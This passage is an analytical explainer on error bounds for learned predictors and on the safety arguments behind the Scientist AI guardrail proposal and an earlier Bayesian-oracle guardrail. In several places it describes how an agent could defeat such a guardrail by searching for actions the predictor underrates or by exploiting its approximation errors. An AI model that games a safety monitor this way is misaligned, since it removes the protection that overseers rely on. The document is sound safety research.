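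A small enough average error therefore ensures low regret when the candidates and their weights are fixed and every weight is positive. But no positive bound ε on the average error is enough for all training distributions. If a worthless action has weight ε, the model can give it a value of 1 and predict everything else exactly. The average error is then ε, but the regret can be almost 1.

Language-model systems make a similar selection when they generate several answers and return the one that a learned reward model scores highest. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) proves that no selection algorithm can guarantee regret below a certain limit. This limit depends on the reward model's average error over the answers to a prompt and on *coverage*, which is how well the original model's answers represent those that a better policy would give. If good answers are rare in the original model's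 output, the reward model can score them inaccurately and still have a small average error.

### Errors along a plan

For a plan with many steps, the errors that matter are those at the states the plan visits. Suppose that at each such state, the model's probability for any event at the next step is off by at most e. We can then pair simulated and real runs so that they separate at any given step with probability at most e. The probability that they have separated after H steps is at most He, so the predicted chance of reaching a goal is off by at most He. With e = 0.001 and 100 steps, that is 10 percentage points. If the error varies between states, we can replace He with the sum, over the steps, of the average error at the states the plan visits in reality.

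This is a simple form of the *simulation lemma*, which *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) credits to Kearns and Singh. If the plan earns a reward at every step, the errors accumulate and the bound grows with the square of the number of steps. According to the survey, this is why some methods simulate fewer than about ten steps at a time. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (2024) gives a tighter bound that grows less than proportionally with the model's error.

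For long plans with a small excess log loss, applying Pinsker's inequality to the whole sequence gives a tighter bound than applying it to each step and adding the results. If the average excess is 0.0001 nats at the states the plan visits, the total over 100 steps is 0.01 nats. The whole-sequence bound then limits the error in any event's probability to √(0.01/2), or about 0.07, while the step-by-step bound is about 0.7.

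But a developer usually knows the average over training queries, not over the queries that arise under the new plan. If the plan visits only states that make up 0.1% of training data, the class bound allows an excess of 0.1 nats per step. The total over 100 steps can then reach 10 nats, which makes the bound vacuous. The survey's second version of the lemma therefore includes a term for how far the new plan's behaviour departs from the behaviour that produced the training data.

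*Predict the Reward, Not the World* proposes predicting a candidate's final value directly, so that simulation errors don't add up. With an error of at most 0.01 per step, a 50-step simulation can be off by 0.5. The regret bound is twice the error, so it becomes 1, which is vacuous. A direct prediction with an error of at most 0.05 gives a regret of at most 0.1, but this error limit must hold for every candidate, which a small average error does not guarantee.

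### New data and penalties for uncertainty

One remedy is to collect data under the new plan. In the example with 1,000 actions, a single trial of the overrated action shows that it is worthless. Once the model is retrained on that result, the planner can choose the best action. If the model overrates 50 actions, correcting them may take 50 bad trials, which is acceptable only if the mistakes do little harm or the trials are run in a simulator.

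*Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) applies this remedy to planners that improve a plan by following the slope of its predicted score. Developers often train world models on recordings of experts, but these planners can choose actions unlike any in the recordings. The method repeatedly adds the planner's trajectories to the training data, so the model learns about the states that the planner's actions lead to.

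The taxi results support training on a wider range of states, although the researchers chose the routes in advance. When three quarters of the steps were detours, a model trained on 31 million altered shortest paths completed no routes, while a model of the same size trained on 91 million random walks completed 51%. The second model trained on about three times as many routes, but the difference is probably due mainly to the variety of situations in them.

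A planner can also penalise uncertain predictions. Suppose five separately trained models give the overrated action values of 1, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Their mean is 0.4 and their standard deviation is 0.32, so subtracting one standard deviation leaves a score of 0.08. If all five models value the best action at 0.9, the planner now chooses it. But if all five value the overrated action at 1, the penalty is zero and the planner still makes the same mistake. Models trained on the same data may well share such errors, as the token losses of language models suggest.

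*A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* describes a related method, ACID, which adds an error term from another model to the planning cost, and reports gains across four world models. But such a penalty can also make a planner reject a good action because the training data contain few similar cases. Testing the action would resolve the uncertainty, but if the action might cause irreversible harm, the planner may have to accept a worse action instead.

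## What does the Scientist AI safety argument claim about individual queries?

The guardrail in the Scientist AI proposal has to judge an action before anyone tries it. An agent that searches for actions the guardrail will approve may find one whose risk the predictor understates, which is the same problem a planner faces when it searches a world model. Bengio and colleagues (2026) argue that the predictor will become accurate, in terms of the share of queries it answers accurately. They argue separately that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor, where the danger is the harm that a long series of answers could cause.

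### From a unique optimum to most deployment queries

The paper lists requirements for a training process instead of specifying an algorithm. Under Requirement 3.34, the objective J must be zero only at the Bayesian posterior over a permitted family of queries. When J is an average of excess log losses, it is the same quantity as ε.

Bengio and colleagues assume that for deployment queries, which are the ones users care about, the share with an error above some tolerance shrinks to zero as training continues, and that the tolerance does too. For training queries, this follows if the average excess loss, J, falls to zero. By Pinsker's and Markov's inequalities, the share with an error of at least δ is at most J/(2δ²). If δ is the cube root of J, this bound is half the cube root of J, so δ and the bound both go to zero as J does. When J is 0.0001, at most about 2.3% of training queries have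 an error of 0.0464 or more.

The same conclusion holds for any fixed deployment distribution λ if every query has some training weight, although there is then no bound on how much training it takes. A finite set of queries makes up 99.9% of λ, and after enough training the predictor is accurate on all of them. The argument fails if λ depends on the predictor. An agent that keeps proposing actions until the current predictor rates one as safe will shift λ towards the queries that the predictor still gets wrong.

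Bengio and colleagues use their assumption to derive a property they call *epistemic caution*. A predictor fails at level ρ on a query if it answers below ρ/2 when the posterior is above ρ, or above 1 − ρ/2 when the posterior is below 1 − ρ. At ρ = 1%, an answer of 0.4% is a failure if the posterior is 2%. The predictor is epistemically cautious if the share of deployment queries with such failures goes to zero for every ρ. This follows from the assumption because every failure is an error of more than ρ/2, so once the tolerance is below ρ/2, all failures are among the queries whose share goes to zero. The proof gives no guarantee if the assumption is false.

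After finite training, failures can still be common. A failure at ρ = 1% has an excess loss of at least 0.0019 nats, so J = 0.0001 allows failures on up to 5.1% of training queries. At ρ = 10%, the limit is 0.48%. Bengio and colleagues compare the remaining overconfidence to the failure of a well-established scientific theory when experiments reach untested conditions.

The Scientist AI safety argument uses safety margins for decisions that depend on a threshold. If the tolerance is 0.4 percentage points and the guardrail must keep the posterior risk below 1%, it should accept only answers below 0.6%. This works except on a small share β of queries, where the error exceeds the tolerance. But if a class of hazards makes up less than β of all queries, the margin may be too small for every query in that class.

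### Does every answer converge?

Proposition 4.16 appears to give a stronger guarantee. It concerns statements whose truth follows from the data, and its proof uses *pointwise* convergence, meaning that the error on each query in the family goes to zero as training resources grow. The proof bases this convergence on the unique minimum and "enough computation".

For an average objective, we can check this inference. The class bound, applied to a single query, gives

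L(x) ≤ J/π(x).

If J goes to zero, the right-hand side also goes to zero for every query with positive weight. The pointwise claim is therefore correct if training brings J to zero. But how small J must be to give a useful bound for a query depends on that query's weight, as the table shows.

| Training weight of the query | Largest excess loss at J = 0.0001 | J that guarantees an error of at most 0.1 |
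|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01 nats | 0.0002 |
| 0.01% | 1 nat | 0.000002 |
| One in a billion | 100,000 nats | 2 × 10^−11 |
| 10^−30 | 10^26 nats | 2 × 10^−32 |

Every answer can converge even if some answer is badly wrong at every stage of training. Suppose the queries have training weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. At stage k, the predictor is perfect except on the k-th query, where it makes the drastic error of answering 0.001 instead of 0.5. J is then 2.76/2^k, which halves at each stage and is below 0.0001 by stage 15. The predictor gets each query wrong at only one stage, so every answer converges.

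The paper limits the length of queries, so with a fixed vocabulary the family is finite and its smallest weight sets a common rate. This doesn't help in practice, because in a family of 10^100 queries at least one has a weight of 10^−100 or less. J would have to fall to about 2 × 10^−102 before this argument guaranteed an error of at most 0.1 on every query.

This argument gives no guarantee for a query with zero weight. The requirement of a unique minimum formally excludes such queries, but a real training run estimates J from a sample. If it draws 10^13 queries from a family of 10^100, it misses almost all of them, and the sampled loss doesn't directly depend on the answers to the missed queries. The accuracy of those answers depends on how the network generalises.

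Bengio and colleagues point out that Proposition 4.16 does not apply to most statements, because the data rarely determine whether a statement is true. For uncertain statements, they consider claims such as "the posterior probability of this event is below 1%". Such a claim is either true or false once the prior and the data are fixed, so the predictor could in principle learn to judge it. But judging it correctly for a particular event again requires accuracy on that query.

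The design can also use extra computation on a single query. A second trained component, the *Explainer*, generates intermediate statements, such as the steps of a proof, and the system averages over the predictor's probabilities for them. This may improve on a direct answer. But the predictor supplies all the probabilities, so if they are wrong across a whole topic, the average may have the same error.

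### How the guardrail uses the predictor

The designers specify a harmful event H. For each answer the system might release, the guardrail compares the estimated probability of H after releasing the answer with the probability after withholding it. It converts each probability p to log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), and withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds by at least a threshold α.

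Suppose the posterior probability of harm is 0.1% if the system withholds an answer and 50% if the system releases it. The correct increase in log-odds is 6.9. If the predictor gives 0.1% in both cases, the estimated increase is zero and the guardrail releases the answer.

Bengio and colleagues require such queries to have a total training weight of at least τ_s, so that training does not neglect them. By the class bound, the mean excess loss on these queries is then at most J/τ_s. With τ_s = 1% and J = 0.0001, the bound is 0.01 nats.

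A mean of 0.01 nats still permits many errors. The predictor could make the 2.76-nat error on 0.36% of safety queries, or 3.6 million in a billion. Alternatively, it could understate a 1% risk tenfold on up to 71% of them. The requirement sets no minimum weight for any hazard, so if one hazard makes up 0.3% of safety queries, the predictor could make the 2.76-nat error on every query about it. These figures apply to the mix of safety queries in training, and an agent may produce a different mix.

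Small increases in risk can also add up. If 1,000 releases each raise the log-odds of harm by 0.01 and these increases add together, a probability of 0.1% becomes about 96%. The paper therefore sets a second threshold, A_safe, for the increase over a whole deployment. It assumes that the guardrail would stay within this threshold if every estimate equalled the posterior. Bengio and colleagues say that this assumption does not follow from the rule for single releases and that developers must check it for each deployment.

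### A bound on the chance of a dangerous predictor

The safety theorem doesn't try to show that particular answers are right. It calls a predictor *dangerous* if deploying it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of H by more than A_safe, compared with never answering. The posterior supplies the probabilities in this definition. Training involves chance, for example in the initial weights and the order of the data, so it could produce many different predictors. The theorem limits the probability that the result is a dangerous one:

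1. Group all possible predictors into *loss bands*, which are narrow ranges of J.
2. Let R be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band when the weights are random, before any training.
3. Let C be the largest factor by which training raises this share in any band.

Then, at every step of training,

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C · R.

This holds because the share of dangerous predictors in each band is at most C times its initial value, and that initial value is at most R. The overall probability is a weighted average of these shares, so it is also at most CR. If R is 10^−12 and C is 1,000, the probability is at most one in a billion. If R is 0.001, the same C gives a bound of 1, which is vacuous. The theorem requires only that C be finite, and Bengio and colleagues describe it as algebraic once that condition holds. Its usefulness depends on separate arguments that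 R and C are small.

A predictor that is not dangerous in this sense can still answer some queries badly, and the theorem does not limit the error in any single answer, such as the answer to a doctor's one question. Bengio and colleagues say their argument does not cover harm from uncoordinated honest mistakes or deliberate misuse. LawZero, the nonprofit where Bengio is scientific director, announced the paper in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which describes the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions and does not cover "one-off honest mistakes". The theorem also doesn't cover errors in the posterior, which may assign too low a probability to a hazard if the data contain little evidence of it. A forum post, *Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, objects to the wider proposal on other grounds, including that the consequences of its success have not been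 thought through.

Formally, H can be any event. But if a single wrong release could cause H, many kinds of error would make a predictor dangerous, and R might be too large for the bound to be useful. The argument that R is small is therefore about harms that require many errors or very large errors.

### Ten thousand errors

The paper illustrates this with a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. The harmful event is severe psychological harm to a group of initially healthy users. Suppose this requires the guardrail to pass 100 harmful replies to each of 100 users, or 10,000 in all. If 1% of the predictors in a loss band make any given error, and the errors are independent, the share that make all 10,000 is 0.01^10,000, or 10^−20,000. Bengio and colleagues stress that the 1% is only illustrative and that their theorem does not assume independence.

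A limit of 0.0001 nats on the average excess loss J would not alone rule out the 10,000 errors. If there are a billion equally weighted queries and each error has an excess loss of 2.76 nats, the errors add only 0.0000276 nats to J. Giving safety queries a combined weight of 1% rules out the errors only if there are few such queries. With 100,000 equally weighted safety queries, the errors would raise J to 0.0028 nats, far above the limit. With more than 2.76 million, J could stay below the limit. The case against this disaster therefore depends on the premises about R and C.

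The number of possible error patterns supports the rarity premise. There are more than 10^54,000 ways to choose 10,000 queries from a billion, and if all these patterns were about equally likely, any particular harmful pattern would be extremely unlikely.

However, trained networks often fail on whole topics at once. On Michaud and colleagues' artificial tasks, a network typically either learned a subtask or failed on all of it. A predictor that hasn't learned to recognise gradual manipulation could misjudge all 10,000 replies for the same reason. If 1% of the predictors in a band have this gap, and the gap is enough to cause H, then R is at least 1%. The definition of a dangerous predictor depends only on the resulting risk, so these predictors count as dangerous even if they have no goals.

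### Why dangerous predictors might be rare

In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio argues that predictors with goals occupy an exponentially small part of the space of possible predictors. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) give the intuition behind this. Pursuing a goal in a complex world takes many coordinated choices, each adapted to the circumstances, and a network with random weights is unlikely to make them.

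An appendix to the 2026 paper by Bengio and colleagues gives a geometric version. It treats a predictor's deviation from the posterior as an arrow in a space with roughly one dimension per query. Suppose H requires an unusually large part of the arrow's squared length to lie in m particular dimensions out of d. If the arrow points in a random direction, this part is m/d on average, and the probability that it is at least some larger value v is at most

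e^(−dD/2),

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from a yes/no probability of v to one of m/d. With a billion dimensions, 10,000 of which matter for H, the average is 0.001%. The probability of even twice that is below 10^−800.

Real networks don't deviate in uniformly random directions, so the appendix corrects for how developers initialise the network, how many different error patterns could cause H, and any information that training provides about where dangerous predictors lie. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the rarity can disappear if harmful errors lie in directions along which predictors can vary widely with little effect on J. Errors on rare queries lie in such directions, because these queries have so little weight in training that even a large error barely changes J.

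The main reason to expect a small C is *consequence invariance*, the requirement that training not reward or select a predictor for what its answers bring about after deployment. If developers rewarded predictors for getting plans approved, training might favour one that understated risks. Under consequence invariance, training can favour dangerous predictors only if danger happens to correlate with something that does affect training, such as how well a predictor fits the data.

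Such a link can arise without goals. Training on an average loss tends to correct errors on common queries first and leave errors on rare ones, regardless of their consequences. If H arises mainly in rare situations, the remaining errors may be concentrated where they do the most harm. The weight τ_s counteracts this for safety queries as a group, but not for rare hazards within that group.

Developers can't compute R or C directly. Bengio and colleagues propose training many predictors and searching for dangerous ones among those with similar losses. Finding many would show that R or C is not small, but finding none wouldn't prove that both are small. R is especially hard to estimate because it describes random networks with the same low loss as trained ones, and such networks are extremely rare. They suggest using sampling methods from statistical physics. For C, they suggest using a harmless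 set of predictors as a stand-in for the dangerous set and testing whether quantities that guide training, such as gradients, predict which predictors belong to it.

The paper also gives a simpler result that doesn't depend on C being small. If the predictor's answers converge to the posterior, the guarded system's risk approaches that of an ideal guardrail, which the paper assumes is within A_safe. This result holds only in the limit of unlimited training, so it guarantees nothing about a predictor whose training has stopped.

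### An earlier bound for each action

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) describe a guardrail that bounds the risk of each action separately. They compare it to a committee of experts whose theories all fit the data. One theory is correct, but nobody knows which. The committee may underestimate the risk if it averages the experts' harm estimates and the correct expert is in the minority, but it can't if it uses the highest estimate.

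The guardrail ignores the least plausible theories. It ranks theories by posterior probability and keeps a theory if its posterior is at least a fraction α of the combined posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it. It then uses the highest harm probability that any remaining theory assigns to the action. Let w be the prior weight of the true theory. If α is less than δw, then with probability at least 1 − δ the guardrail does not underestimate the true harm probability at any time or in any context.

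The proof uses a version of Markov's inequality for sequences. As data arrive, one divided by the true theory's posterior does not increase on average, so the probability that it ever grows by a factor of 1/δ is at most δ. If it never grows that much, the true theory's posterior stays above δw, and therefore above α. The guardrail then always keeps the true theory, because the combined posterior of any set of theories is at most 1.

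The guarantee applies to each query, including queries about actions unlike any in the data. The failure probability δ is the probability of an unlucky sequence of observations, not the share of queries that fail. However, the guarantee requires the true theory to have positive prior weight. The 2026 proposal has a similar requirement, which Bengio and colleagues support by allowing any theory that someone could express in language, mathematics or code.

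A broad prior makes the guardrail very cautious. If the true theory has a weight of 2^−1000 and δ is 1%, α must be below about 10^−303. The guardrail may then keep theories that are almost certainly false, and if even one of them predicts harm from every action, it will block every action. If the observations are independent draws from one distribution, the true theory eventually becomes the most probable, though the theorem does not determine how much data this takes. The guardrail can then rely on a single theory, the one with the highest product of posterior and harm probability, because that theory's harm estimate can't be lower than the true harm probability.

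Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrail in a simulated game with ten actions and 1,024 possible hidden rules for the rewards. A reward above a threshold caused an explosion that ended the game. With a small α, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so explosions were rare but rewards were low. With α close to 1, it rarely rejected an action, and explosions were frequent. At high values of α, it also usually underestimated the risk of actions with a 50% chance of an explosion. For the guarantee to hold with δ = 1%, α would have to be below 0.00001.

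In a game this small, a computer can calculate the posterior exactly. For theories of the real world, Bengio and colleagues expect to need neural networks to estimate the posterior and find the cautious theories. The guarantee applies only to the exact values. If the true theory gives an action a harm probability of 0.5 but the network estimates it as 0.001, the guardrail may allow the action. In their 2024 paper, Bengio and colleagues list such approximation errors as an open problem, along with the danger that the agent proposing the actions learns to exploit them.
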